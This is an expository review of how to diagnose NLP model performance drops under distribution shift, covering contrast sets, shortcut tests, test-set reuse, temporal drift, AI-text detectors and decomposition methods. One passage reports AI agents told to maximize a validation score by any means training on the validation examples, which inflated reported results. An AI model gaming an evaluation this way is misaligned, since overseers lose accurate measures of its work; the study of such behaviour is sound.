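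Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and existing models performed up to 25 percent worse on them than on the original tests. One person could often write 1,000 items in about a week. They recommend that the people who made a dataset write its contrast set without looking at a model's answers, so that the edits don't target one model's weaknesses. They also warn that although a contrast set can reveal a failure, good results on it never prove that a model has learned the task, since nobody can write every possible edit.

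Elangovan and colleagues propose a scoring rule for such tests, based on the matching of patients in medical studies. Each test item gets an edited partner, and the model earns a point only if it gets both right. Their example has three pairs:

| Original | Edited partner | Score for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| "The movie is good." (wrong) | "The movie is bad." (right) | 0 |
| "The flower is pretty." (right) | "The flowers are pretty." (wrong) | 0 |
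| "Tom did a great job." (right) | "Jack did a great job." (right) | 1 |

The model gets four of six sentences right (66.7 percent) when they are scored one at a time, but one of three pairs right (33.3 percent) when they are scored in pairs.

Almost any model that makes mistakes will score lower on pairs than on single texts, even if it doesn't rely on a shortcut. If a classifier gets each text right with probability *a*, and its errors within a pair are independent, it gets both right with probability *a*². A classifier that scores 92 percent on single texts would then score about 85 percent on pairs. When the edit reverses the correct label, a classifier that guesses at random gets 50 percent of single texts and 25 percent of pairs right. A classifier that relies only on a director's name, which the edit leaves unchanged, also gets 50 percent of single texts right but none of the pairs.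 A team should therefore report both scores, and suspect a shortcut if the score for reversed pairs is well below *a*².

### Why a score on another dataset may miss a shortcut

Testing a model on another dataset takes less work than editing texts, and researchers often assume that it also exposes shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption on ten models trained on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset where each answer is a phrase from a given passage. It covers five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question, or choosing the name that appears first in the passage when the question begins with "who".

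For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's held-out questions into those it can solve and those it can't, and measured how much the model's accuracy differed between the two groups. They then ranked the models by how little they relied on shortcuts, and compared this with their ranking on SQuAD and on five other datasets. To compare rankings they used Kendall's τ. If *C* pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and *D* pairs are in the opposite order, then, without ties,

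$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. The ranking by ordinary SQuAD score had a τ of 0.70 with the ranking by reliance on shortcuts, so about 38 of the 45 pairs of models were in the same order in both. τ was only 0.09 for Natural Questions and 0.25 for SearchQA, another set of questions. The model with the best score on Natural Questions lost 4.7 percent of its accuracy on average when a shortcut stopped working, compared with 3.6 percent for the model that relied on shortcuts least.

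The other three datasets did slightly better than SQuAD, with values from 0.75 to 0.81, but differences this small mean little with only ten models. SQuAD also had an advantage, because its ordinary scores and the measurements of reliance came from the same held-out questions. Still, the low values for Natural Questions and SearchQA are a good reason not to treat every other dataset as a test for shortcuts.

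Part of the explanation is that datasets share shortcuts. A model that Štefánik and colleagues trained on SearchQA lost 16.2 percent of its accuracy when SQuAD's shortcuts stopped working, compared with 3.2 percent for one trained on SQuAD. A model that uses a shared shortcut can do well on both datasets, so it may be relying on the shortcut even if its accuracy doesn't drop. But sharing can't be the whole explanation. Training on TriviaQA made a model nearly as dependent on the shortcuts as training on SearchQA did, yet TriviaQA was the best of the five datasets for ranking models by their reliance on shortcuts. The researchers suspect that the unusual formatting of SearchQA and Natural Questions affects scores on those datasets more than shortcuts do.

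### Current large language models

Large language models can also answer many test items without information the task is supposed to require. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model shown only the answer options, without the image or the question, scored 51 percent on MMMU Pro, a benchmark of ten-option multiple-choice questions about images, where guessing would give 10 percent. But a model that can pick an answer from the options alone doesn't necessarily do so when it also has the question.

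In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions themselves. GPT-5 chose correctly on 55.7 percent of items from ARC, a set of school science questions. To see how the models chose, the researchers read 180 of the reasoning texts that three of them wrote. Some texts used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question and chose the right answer on ARC, its guess had the same meaning as the real question 83 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it chose the wrong answer.

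A model needs knowledge of the subject to work out a missing question, so a high score without the question doesn't prove that it used a shortcut. The score could also come from leakage, which Balepur and colleagues can't rule out. A model's reasoning text is only indirect evidence of what it does, but editing the items can test it. In one item, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" from a list with a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model no longer got the item right without the question.

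In *BenchMarker* (2026), models scored much higher on the items they could answer from the options alone. But when the researchers counted only the items that models solved through shortcuts, accuracy was slightly lower than on the rest. A team that treats every correct answer given without the question as a shortcut could therefore greatly overestimate how much shortcuts raise a score.

The most recent study of sentence pairs tries to separate shortcuts from memorized test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from the sentences and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained. If *s* is the score on intact text, *s*′ the score without nouns and *c* the score from guessing, that share is

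$$R=100\cdot\frac{s'-c}{s-c}$$

Researchers tested eight large language models and RoBERTa. The systems that answer directly kept 36 to 72 percent of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI, a dataset of items that people wrote to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, the only one that reasons before answering, kept 43 percent on MNLI and 38 percent on ANLI.

Deleting words can also push a model toward one answer, which makes its score misleading. With the nouns deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer for 87 percent of the MNLI items. It seemed to keep only 22 percent of its advantage, but correcting for this tendency raised the figure to 49 percent. A team that tests for shortcuts by deleting text should therefore check how often the model gives each answer.

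MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorized its items. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items from Wikipedia text that appeared after September 1, 2026. Some had second sentences written in MNLI's style, with its typical cues, and others avoided the best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight large models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75 percent) than on the others (37 to 57 percent). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed cues such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept less of their advantage on the MNLI-style items than on the others. The models could not have memorized these new items, so the cues are a better explanation. The two styles also differed in length, and only one person had checked the label for most items, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

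The same models scored 93 to 98 percent on the intact items without the cues, so although they can use MNLI's cues, removing them would cause little or no drop on simple items like these. Even if a dataset contains a shortcut that a model can use, the shortcut may not be the cause of the drop a team is trying to explain.

When a large model relies on a shortcut, it is often impossible to trace where the shortcut came from. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on links between a sentence's structure and its topic, and do worse when a familiar structure appears with a different topic. The researchers call this explanation speculative for GPT-4o and Llama 4 because they can't confirm that either model was trained on the dataset where they found the links. Changing a sentence's structure while keeping its meaning would still show whether the model's answer depends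 on the structure, since this test doesn't require access to the training data.

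## Showing that a change in the data caused the drop

Suppose the earlier checks have found no fault, and the film review classifier still scores 92 percent on film reviews and 80 percent on restaurant reviews. To show that the change of source caused the drop, the team has to change the source and keep everything else the same. It needs restaurant reviews collected and scored the same way as the film reviews, with the same selection rules, annotator instructions and scoring script. It also needs a new batch of film reviews, because otherwise it can't separate the effect of restaurants from the effect of collecting data a second time. Testing many models shows whether the drop is specific to one of them, and human scores show whether the new reviews are harder to classify.

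### The three parts of a drop

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, split a drop into three parts. Let *S* be the old test set, drawn from a distribution *D*, and *S*′ the new one, drawn from *D*′. If *a<sub>S</sub>* is a model's score on *S*, and *a<sub>D</sub>* its expected score on the whole of *D*, then

$$a_S-a_{S'}=\underbrace{(a_S-a_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(a_D-a_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(a_{D'}-a_{S'})}_{\text{sampling gap}}$$

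(They write this with errors instead of scores, and call the last part the generalization gap.)

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the old test set overstates the model's performance. It arises from adaptive overfitting, in which developers try many versions on the same test set and keep the best, which usually scored well partly by luck. Leaked test items widen the gap because they also make the model depend on *S*. The distribution gap is the effect of the change in the data, and the sampling gap is the effect of chance in which items end up in the new test set.

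A second sample from *D* gives an estimate of *a<sub>D</sub>*, which nobody can measure directly. If the classifier scores 92 percent on the old film reviews, 91 percent on new ones and 80 percent on restaurant reviews, the adaptivity gap is about one point and the distribution gap about 11, both subject to sampling error.

### Four new test sets for SQuAD

SQuAD was a good place to look for adaptive overfitting because researchers had competed on its leaderboard for almost four years. Miller and colleagues built four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, with passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of household goods. For the Wikipedia set, they drew 48 articles that SQuAD had not used from its original list of 10,000, using the versions online when SQuAD came out in June 2016. They matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's. The crowd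 workers who wrote the questions had the same instructions, interface and time as the original workers, and the same pay, adjusted for inflation.

The researchers then ran more than 100 models from the leaderboard, using the exact software each team had submitted. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practicing on 500. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

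| Source of the new passages | Average drop for models (F1) | Drop for people (F1) | Gain on the new set per point gained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting. If years of competition had favored models that scored well by luck, the newest models' scores would be the most inflated, and their scores on new Wikipedia text would level off. But the new scores rise almost in a straight line with the old ones. The line is slightly flatter than it would be without any overfitting. XLNet, the best model, lost 2.7 points, while the much weaker AllenNLP BiDAF lost 0.7. However, people also lost 2.7 points from the same starting score as XLNet, 95.1, though nobody had selected them for their SQuAD scores. Slightly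 harder questions or less reliable reference answers would explain both losses.

The human scores also help in checking whether the larger drops came from harder questions. People scored only 0.3 points lower on Amazon reviews than on new Wikipedia text, while the models scored about 16 points lower. Miller and colleagues also checked for differences in difficulty by sorting the questions by type of answer, sentence structure and the reasoning needed, then calculating how far a different mix of questions would lower the scores. The change in mix explained only a small part of the drops.

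It helps to test many models, because a team that tested only XLNet would have greatly overestimated the effect of switching to news. On *New York Times* text, XLNet lost nearly 10 F1 points, and its share of exactly correct answers fell by 40 points. Other models with similar SQuAD scores lost far less, including a variant called XLNet-123. XLNet's answers still overlapped with the correct ones, so the problem may lie in how this version handles the text, although standardizing special characters did not fix it.

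The study is strong evidence that the change of source caused the drops on Reddit and Amazon text. It doesn't show which property of the new text was responsible, because Reddit posts differ from Wikipedia articles in subject, vocabulary and formality. The questions changed too, because crowd workers wrote new ones for each source. The models may also have relied on shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question, that might work less often on product reviews.

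### How much reusing a test set inflates a score

In principle, choosing the model with the highest test score can noticeably inflate that score. If 30 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 92 percent and make errors independently, the best of them will score nearly 94 percent on average in a test of 1,000 film reviews. Real models tend to get the same items wrong, so the inflation is smaller.

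Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning on the test set by doing it deliberately. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, three of them language tasks from GLUE. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, such as the learning rate, then picked one version by its score on separate validation data and one by its score on the test set. On the language tasks, picking by the test set raised the average test score by 0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and the task. The ranking of the models barely changed when all of them had this advantage, but when only one had it, that model often overtook others. They chose the settings at random, so developers who adjust settings after each result might overfit more.

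AI agents can try many more versions of a model than a person can. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents based on Claude Opus improve models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents saw only a validation score, and performance on hidden data improved along with it on all eight datasets. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on hidden data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) adds that leaderboards make overfitting easier when they publish more than a single overall score.

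Some large language models show the expected pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Leakage could also be the cause of this drop. Two older models, trained only on data from before 2021, scored about the same on both sets, which is further evidence that the new GSM1k problems are not harder.

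For an ordinary classifier, then, reusing the test set might explain two or three points of a drop, but hardly 12.

### Names in the news of 1996 and 2020

In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) changed the date of the text instead of its source. For almost 20 years, researchers had used CoNLL-2003 to train and test programs that find names of people, places and organizations. Its test set consists of Reuters articles from late 1996. Liu and Ritter collected about the same amount of Reuters text from December 5 to 7, 2020, and labeled it by the CoNLL-2003 conventions.

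The annotators mixed old articles in with the new ones to check that they were following those conventions. Their labels for the old articles matched the original labels with an F1 of 95.5, and the two annotators matched each other with an F1 of 96.2. Differences in labeling are therefore too small to explain a large drop. The old test set contains many tables of sports results, which supply more than half of its personal names, but removing the tables did not affect the results.

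They trained over 20 models on the original training articles and tested each on both sets, usually averaging over five seeds. The last column gives the change relative to the 1996 score.

| Model | Latest pretraining text | F1, 1996 articles | F1, 2020 articles | Change (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 2014 | 91.0 | 72.6 | −20.3 |
| BiLSTM-CNN-CRF | 2014 | 90.3 | 84.4 | −6.5 |
| BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo | 2011 | 92.4 | 87.1 | −5.7 |
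| T5, 60 million parameters | 2019 | 88.9 | 86.4 | −2.9 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 2019 | 92.6 | 93.2 | +0.7 |
| RoBERTa Large | 2019 | 92.7 | 93.3 | +0.6 |
| LUKE | 2019 | 94.3 | 95.3 | +1.1 |

Liu and Ritter give two reasons to think that adaptive overfitting did not cause the drops. Across models, each additional point on the 1996 articles corresponded to about 2.7 more on the 2020 articles, so the progress on the old test was real. This slope alone can't rule out overfitting, because it would be the same if overfitting had raised every model's old score by two points. They therefore also pooled the CoNLL-2003 articles, drew a new random split and retrained the models. If developers had tuned their designs to the old test set, scores should have fallen on the new one, but they rose for 15 of the 17 models reported, by up to 3 percent.

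They tried only one such split and acknowledge that it may have been easy. A random split also puts articles from the same few days of December 1996 into both training and test data, and this overlap could raise scores. Either effect might hide a point or two of overfitting, but not the 18 points that BiLSTM-CRF lost.

Every model was tested on the same 2020 articles, so the shift was the same for all of them, yet BiLSTM-CRF lost 18 points and LUKE gained one. The change in the news therefore can't by itself explain BiLSTM-CRF's drop. A full explanation also has to include a difference between the two models.

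### Does the age of the pretraining text explain the difference?

Liu and Ritter's main candidate for the cause of the drop is the age of the text a model learned from before its training on CoNLL-2003. They call the resulting loss "temporal drift", a term other researchers use for the time between training and test data.

Their best evidence comes from ELMo, a system that supplies other models with numerical representations of words. The original ELMo was trained mostly on news from 2007 to 2011. After Liu and Ritter retrained it on news from 2016 to 2019, the score on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8, while the score on the 1996 articles hardly changed. Newer text helped Flair, a similar system, much less. The gap between its scores on the two test sets shrank by 2.7 points, but more than half of that came from a lower score on the 1996 articles.

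The experiment with RoBERTa is weaker. Liu and Ritter trained the finished model further on news from a single year, producing 13 versions for the years 2007 to 2019. All 13 scored higher on the 2020 articles than on the 1996 ones, by 0.8 to 1.6 percent. The correlation between the year and this gain was 0.55, but the published figures give only about 0.3 without the 2019 version. RoBERTa's original training data also included news up to 2019, so even the 2007 version had been trained on recent news. The experiment therefore can't show how a RoBERTa trained only on old text would do.

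Performance changes also differ widely among models that learned from text of the same age. BiLSTM-CRF and BiLSTM-CNN-CRF both use word representations learned from Wikipedia text up to 2014, but one lost 20 percent and the other less than 7. Their code came from different public repositories, so the gap could also come from how each prepares the text. All sizes of T5 learned from the same web text of April 2019, yet the smallest lost 2.9 percent and the largest gained 0.7.

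Liu and Ritter also list model size, architecture and the amount of training data as factors. Their results support the age of the text as one cause of the drop, especially for ELMo, but don't support their conclusion that it is the main cause.

### Detectors of AI-written text

*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) makes a similar comparison with programs that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Shen, Wang and colleagues used MAGE, a collection of human and AI-written texts from ten domains, including Yelp reviews and news. In a leave-one-domain-out design, they trained RoBERTa on nine domains, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each domain had been left out of training.

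When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of human-written texts, the detector caught 80.1 percent of AI-written ones on MAGE's standard test set but an average of 58.8 percent on unfamiliar domains, ranging from 27.4 to 86.6 percent. Its AUROC fell much less, from 98.2 to 93.4.

For 99.4 percent of texts from unfamiliar domains, the detector gave a probability of AI authorship of at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent, but only 69 percent of these confident predictions were correct. It gave 60.4 percent of the human texts a probability of at least 95 percent. The figure of 58.8 percent is therefore optimistic for real use, because it assumes that someone can reset the threshold with labeled texts from the new domain.

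The design excludes some rival causes but not others:

| Rival cause | Does the design exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Texts from new AI models | Yes, the same 27 models wrote the training and test texts |
| Changed labeling rules | Largely, since the label records who wrote the text |
| Leakage | Not for the standard test set, where overlap could inflate the score |
| Chance | Only partly, with one seed and at most 500 human texts per domain |
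| Harder texts | No |
| Shortcuts | No |

The most serious omission is a check on whether the test sets were equally difficult. The scores of 80.1 and 58.8 percent come from different test sets, so the gap could partly reflect a difference in difficulty. Shen and colleagues don't report how a detector trained on all ten domains does on the texts used in the leave-one-out tests. They did find that the detector trained on MAGE caught 89.6 percent of the AI texts in HC3, a separate collection of answers by people and ChatGPT. HC3 was unfamiliar too, but the detector did better on it than on MAGE's own test set, probably because HC3 is easier.

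Other work also suggests that AI-text detectors rely on shortcuts. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) concludes that detectors learn what the AI texts in their training data look like instead of what distinguishes AI writing in general. According to *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), they react to how typical a text is, and so flag polished human prose. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) links performance drops to changes in features such as pronouns and verb tense, but the features that matter differ between detectors. An intervention by Borile and Abrate in 2025 is stronger evidence than these correlations. They suppressed neurons in a detector that responded to domain or style, which improved accuracy on out-of-distribution text, according to *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026).

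Shen and colleagues also adapted their detector to each new domain using ten human-written and ten AI-written texts from it. Combining the adapted and original detectors raised the share of AI texts caught to 69.0 percent, recovering almost half of the loss. This is evidence that unfamiliar domains caused part of the loss. But the researchers tried several combinations and reported the best one, so some of the gain may come from adaptive overfitting.

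### The same test items with different training data

Changing the training data instead of the test data removes the problem of unequal difficulty. A team could train one classifier on 10,000 film reviews and another on 10,000 restaurant reviews, then test both on the same new restaurant reviews. Suppose the film classifier scores 80 percent. If the restaurant classifier scores about the same, the reviews are probably hard. If it scores 92 percent, training on film reviews instead of restaurant reviews lowered the score by 12 points.

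Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, applied this design to real requests that people had sent to OpenAI's models. They grouped the requests by date, by type of user and by location, then trained three open models on the requests and answers. Each test compared a model trained on the same group as the test requests with one trained on a different group, and GPT-4o judged which gave the better answer. The similarity score in the table is 1 for identical distributions, and random samples of the requests scored 0.96.

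| What differed | Similarity of the requests | Comparisons lost by the model from the other group | Comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44 percent | 37 percent |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87 percent | 2 percent |
| Location | 0.05 | 88 percent | 1 percent |

Seegmiller and Preum summarize this as an average loss of 73 percent, which means that the models lost 73 percent of comparisons on average, not that quality fell by 73 percent. The similarity of the requests was a poor predictor of how often the models lost. Requests differed least between types of user, but the models lost about as often there as between locations, where the requests had almost nothing in common.

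The comparisons by date are more even partly because one model's training data ran up to the month of the test, and so included the earlier months that the other model was trained on.

In the comparison across types of user, the rival model may have been helped by near copies of the test requests in its training data. Seegmiller and Preum kept the test requests themselves out of that data, but they don't report separating the users, and they observed that heavy users often send variations of the same template. Splitting the data by user would prevent this overlap. The researchers could also compare two models trained on separate random samples from the same group, to measure how lopsided the verdicts are when there is no shift.

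## Dividing the blame between the model and the data

A shortcut lowers a model's performance only when the correlation it relies on weakens. For example, a classifier that judges film reviews by their length keeps its high score while long reviews remain favorable. If a drop requires both the shortcut and the distribution shift, blaming only one of them is incomplete.

### A drop with two causes

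Suppose favorable film reviews usually end with an exclamation mark and unfavorable ones with a period, so that the last character predicts the label correctly 95 percent of the time. In restaurant reviews it does so 50 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Words of praise and complaint predict the label correctly 80 percent of the time in both kinds of review. One classifier uses only the last character, and another uses only those words.

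| Classifier uses | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last character | 95 percent | 50 percent | 45 points |
| The words | 80 percent | 80 percent | None |

Keeping the punctuation classifier on film reviews avoids the drop, and so does replacing it with the word classifier. The shift and the shortcut are both causes, since removing either one prevents the drop. But the replacement works partly by lowering the score on film reviews, which accounts for 15 of the 45 points. The other 30 come from better results on restaurant reviews.

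A classifier that could use both the words and the last character would still have taken the shortcut. If the two clues err independently, the last character is right 83 percent of the time when they disagree about a film review. The most accurate classifier for film reviews therefore always follows the punctuation.

Leakage and scoring faults, by contrast, can cause a drop without any shift, even on new reviews from the same film site. Some code faults do depend on the data, such as a script that cuts off long texts, but a team that can fix the script has little reason to blame the length of the reviews.

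Elangovan and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast when they present their protein study as a case where poor generalization can result from learned surface patterns "rather than data distribution shift". If the distance between two protein names had predicted the right answer as well in the new abstracts as in the old ones, relying on it would not have lowered the score. People had checked only 30 of the new predictions, too few to measure whether the distance had become less predictive.

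### Blaming the cause that is easier to change

Elangovan and colleagues reply that identifying the right cause lets developers choose the most effective correction, and that internal causes are "far more controllable than external ones". For example, a developer can delete the final punctuation from every film review in the training data in an afternoon, but can't make people who review restaurants punctuate the way film reviewers do.

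This is a good reason to look for shortcuts first, but it doesn't show that the shortcut contributed more to the drop. The model also isn't always easier to change than the data. A team that rents a commercial model can't retrain it, but can remove the punctuation from the reviews it sends or use the model only for film reviews. Removing a shortcut can also hurt performance. If the company will only ever classify reviews from the film site, switching to the word classifier loses 15 points without any benefit.

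Elangovan and colleagues accept some surface rules, which they call heuristics and distinguish from spurious correlations. A heuristic is a plausible rule that usually works without deeper comprehension. Treating "good" as praise is a heuristic, although it fails on sarcasm and on "not good". A classifier that uses it would also score lower on a site with more sarcasm, so whether a rule is safe to rely on depends partly on where people will use the model.

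The most useful cause to name also depends on what is being compared. When several models score differently on the same test, as the 100 BERT models did, the most useful cause to name is a difference between the models. A difference between the reviews is the more useful explanation when one classifier loses points on restaurant reviews but not on book reviews.

### Splitting a drop by type of shift

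Statisticians have formal methods for attributing a drop to its causes, most of which keep the model fixed and divide the drop among changes in the data. Economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, as Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*. The decomposition splits an income gap between two groups into a part due to their different characteristics and a part due to different incomes for people with the same characteristics.

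Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a performance drop into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in the labels for given inputs. The difficulty is that they can only compare labels for inputs that occur in both sources. They therefore define a shared distribution *s*, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both the old distribution *p* and the new one *q*:

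$$s(x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Let *r<sub>p</sub>*(*x*) be the model's average penalty on input *x* with labels from the old source, and *r<sub>q</sub>*(*x*) the same with labels from the new one. The increase in error is then

$$\begin{aligned}
R_q(f)-R_p(f)=\;&\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[r_p(X)]-\mathbb{E}_p[r_p(X)]}_{\text{more of the hard familiar inputs}}\\
&+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[r_q(X)-r_p(X)]}_{\text{changed labels}}\\
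&+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[r_q(X)]-\mathbb{E}_s[r_q(X)]}_{\text{new or rare inputs}}
\end{aligned}$$

Nobody can collect data from the shared distribution directly, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which source an input came from. They then give the most weight to inputs whose source is hard to predict.

They tested the method on models that use census records to predict whether a person has a job, and on models that use satellite images to predict land use. The table shows how many percentage points of each drop they attribute to each part.

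| Model and change | Hard familiar inputs | Changed labels | New or rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: from West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Jobs: from people aged 25 or under to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Jobs: from a sample with too many people aged 25 or under to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Land use: standard training, later images | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Land use: DANN training, later images | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

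The results for the job models matched what the researchers had done to the data. In the West Virginia case, they had withheld people's education levels, which are higher in Maryland. People with the same inputs therefore had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland from 61 to 70 percent. For the sample with too many young people, giving more weight to the older people already in it raised accuracy on the general population from 69 to 80 percent.

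The satellite results show how much the attribution depends on the model. Cai and colleagues applied their split to each model's internal features instead of the images. They compared a model trained the standard way with one trained as a domain adversarial neural network (DANN), a method that pushes a model toward features that look alike in both sources. Both models lost about 7 points on the same later images. With standard training, nearly all of the loss came from changes in how often the features occurred, but with DANN, most of it came from a change in which labels went with the same features.

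The attribution also depends on how the team describes the inputs. In the punctuation classifier example, suppose half the reviews in each source are favorable. If the team describes each review only by its last character, the two characters are equally common in both sources, so all 45 points of the drop come from changed labels. If the team uses the full text, and the text determines the correct label, no label has changed. About 7 points then come from hard familiar texts and 38 from new or rare ones.

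Even when researchers agree on the calculation, they may disagree on what to call the result. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) checks whether a drop in a credit-risk model's performance comes from a different mix of borrowers, then whether it comes from covariate shift. It attributes any remaining drop to "intrinsic model degradation", but also interprets it as concept drift, another name for conditional shift. The first name implies that the model is to blame, but a fixed formula for scoring borrowers can't degrade by itself. Concept drift, which means that the world has changed, is the better name unless the earlier steps missed something.

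### Sharing a drop among several changes

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a drop among any number of changes. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint profit among players according to what each contributes. Here the players are separate parts of the data distribution. For every combination of parts, the researchers estimate the drop that would result if only those parts changed. The share of each part is the amount it adds to the drop, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could change. With two parts, texts *T* and labels for given texts *L*, and *v* for the drop from a combination, the share of the texts is

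$$\text{share}(T)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[v(T)+\big(v(T,L)-v(L)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose accuracy would fall by 2 points if only the texts changed, by 5 if only the labels changed, and by 12 if both changed. Each change's share is the average of the drop it causes alone and the further drop it causes once the other change has been made. The texts then account for (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5 points and the labels for (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5. The shares always add up to the whole drop, and a change that never affects the score gets a share of zero.

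One of their experiments closely resembles the punctuation example. They colored pictures of handwritten digits and trained models to tell low digits from high ones. In the training data, the digit matched the label 75 percent of the time, and the color matched it 85 percent of the time. A model with standard training relied on the color, while a second model, trained to resist this shortcut, largely ignored it. When the researchers changed the link between color and label, the method attributed the first model's whole drop to that change, but attributed almost no drop to it for the second. The second model did lose a lot of accuracy when they weakened the link between digit and label. Likewise, the word classifier keeps its 80 percent only if words of praise go with favorable labels as often in the new source as in the old one.

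The method requires researchers to know which variables influence which, and to have measured all of them. It also assumes that the parts can change independently, and that the old data include every kind of item found in the new data. Zhang and colleagues show that the same drop should be attributed differently depending on whether the input influences the label or the label influences the input. Reviews could fit either description. A diner's opinion influences both the words and the star rating, but if annotators assign the labels, the words influence the label.

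Feng and colleagues don't need a full causal map. For each variable, they measure how well a hypothetical change in that variable would explain where the model's performance changed. In their example, a model that predicts hospital readmissions does worse on patients with heart failure. If a few diagnosis codes explain the gap, the hospital can check whether the patients really differ or the staff record diagnoses differently. Retraining may help if the patients differ, but if the difference is in record-keeping, changing that may be the better fix. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first looks for subgroups with a large drop, which an average can hide, and then for the variables that explain the drop.

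These methods divide the blame among changes in the data, with the model held fixed. The Shapley rule would give the shortcut and the shift 22.5 points each of the 45-point drop, because neither produces a drop without the other. A developer can't tell from this equal split which one to fix. The split also depends on which difference in accuracy the developer wants to explain. For the 30-point difference between the word classifier's 80 percent on film reviews and the punctuation classifier's 50 percent on restaurant reviews, the same rule attributes 7.5 points to the change of classifier and 22.5 to the change of reviews.

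*TRACE* (2026) includes a term for a change of model. The paper considers a hospital that replaces its model with one trained on newer data, and sets an upper limit on how much worse the replacement could do on the original patients. It doesn't explain why an unchanged model does worse on new data.

### Why the methods are hard to apply to text

Cai and colleagues warn that their decomposition is invalid if the two sources share no inputs. Text collections come close to this, since even a simple word-counting classifier can separate most of them almost perfectly. Suppose 990 of a team's 1,000 film reviews are so obviously about films that they each get a weight of 0.001. The other ten, such as "I loved every minute of it", could have come from either source and each get a weight of 0.5. Those ten reviews carry 83 percent of the weight, and the estimate is only about as precise as one from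 14 equally weighted reviews. The ten are also short and vague, which makes them a poor basis for conclusions about the other 990.

The team can create more overlap by describing the reviews more coarsely, for example by length and number of negative words. But any relevant difference that the description leaves out may look like a change in the labels, as education did in the census example. The split by Cai and colleagues requires a score that averages a penalty over individual items, so it doesn't directly apply to F1. Both research teams tested their methods on tables and images, not text.

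### Inoculation by fine-tuning

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) propose a further test for a text model that does well on its original test set and badly on a challenge set. They fine-tune the model (continue its training) on a small number of challenge examples, then test it again on both sets. They distinguish three outcomes, illustrated here with invented scores for a classifier that first gets 92 percent of film reviews and 80 percent of restaurant reviews right.

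| Outcome | Film reviews afterward | Restaurant reviews afterward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | 92 percent | 91 percent | The original training data lacked variety |
| Nothing changes | 92 percent | 80 percent | This kind of model can't adapt to the new examples |
| The original score falls | 84 percent | 90 percent | The two sources conflict, for example over how to label three-star reviews |

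The blame falls on the original training data, the design of the model, or a conflict between the datasets. If the gap closes, the model may still have relied on a shortcut before, but it was able to stop once it was given examples where the shortcut fails.

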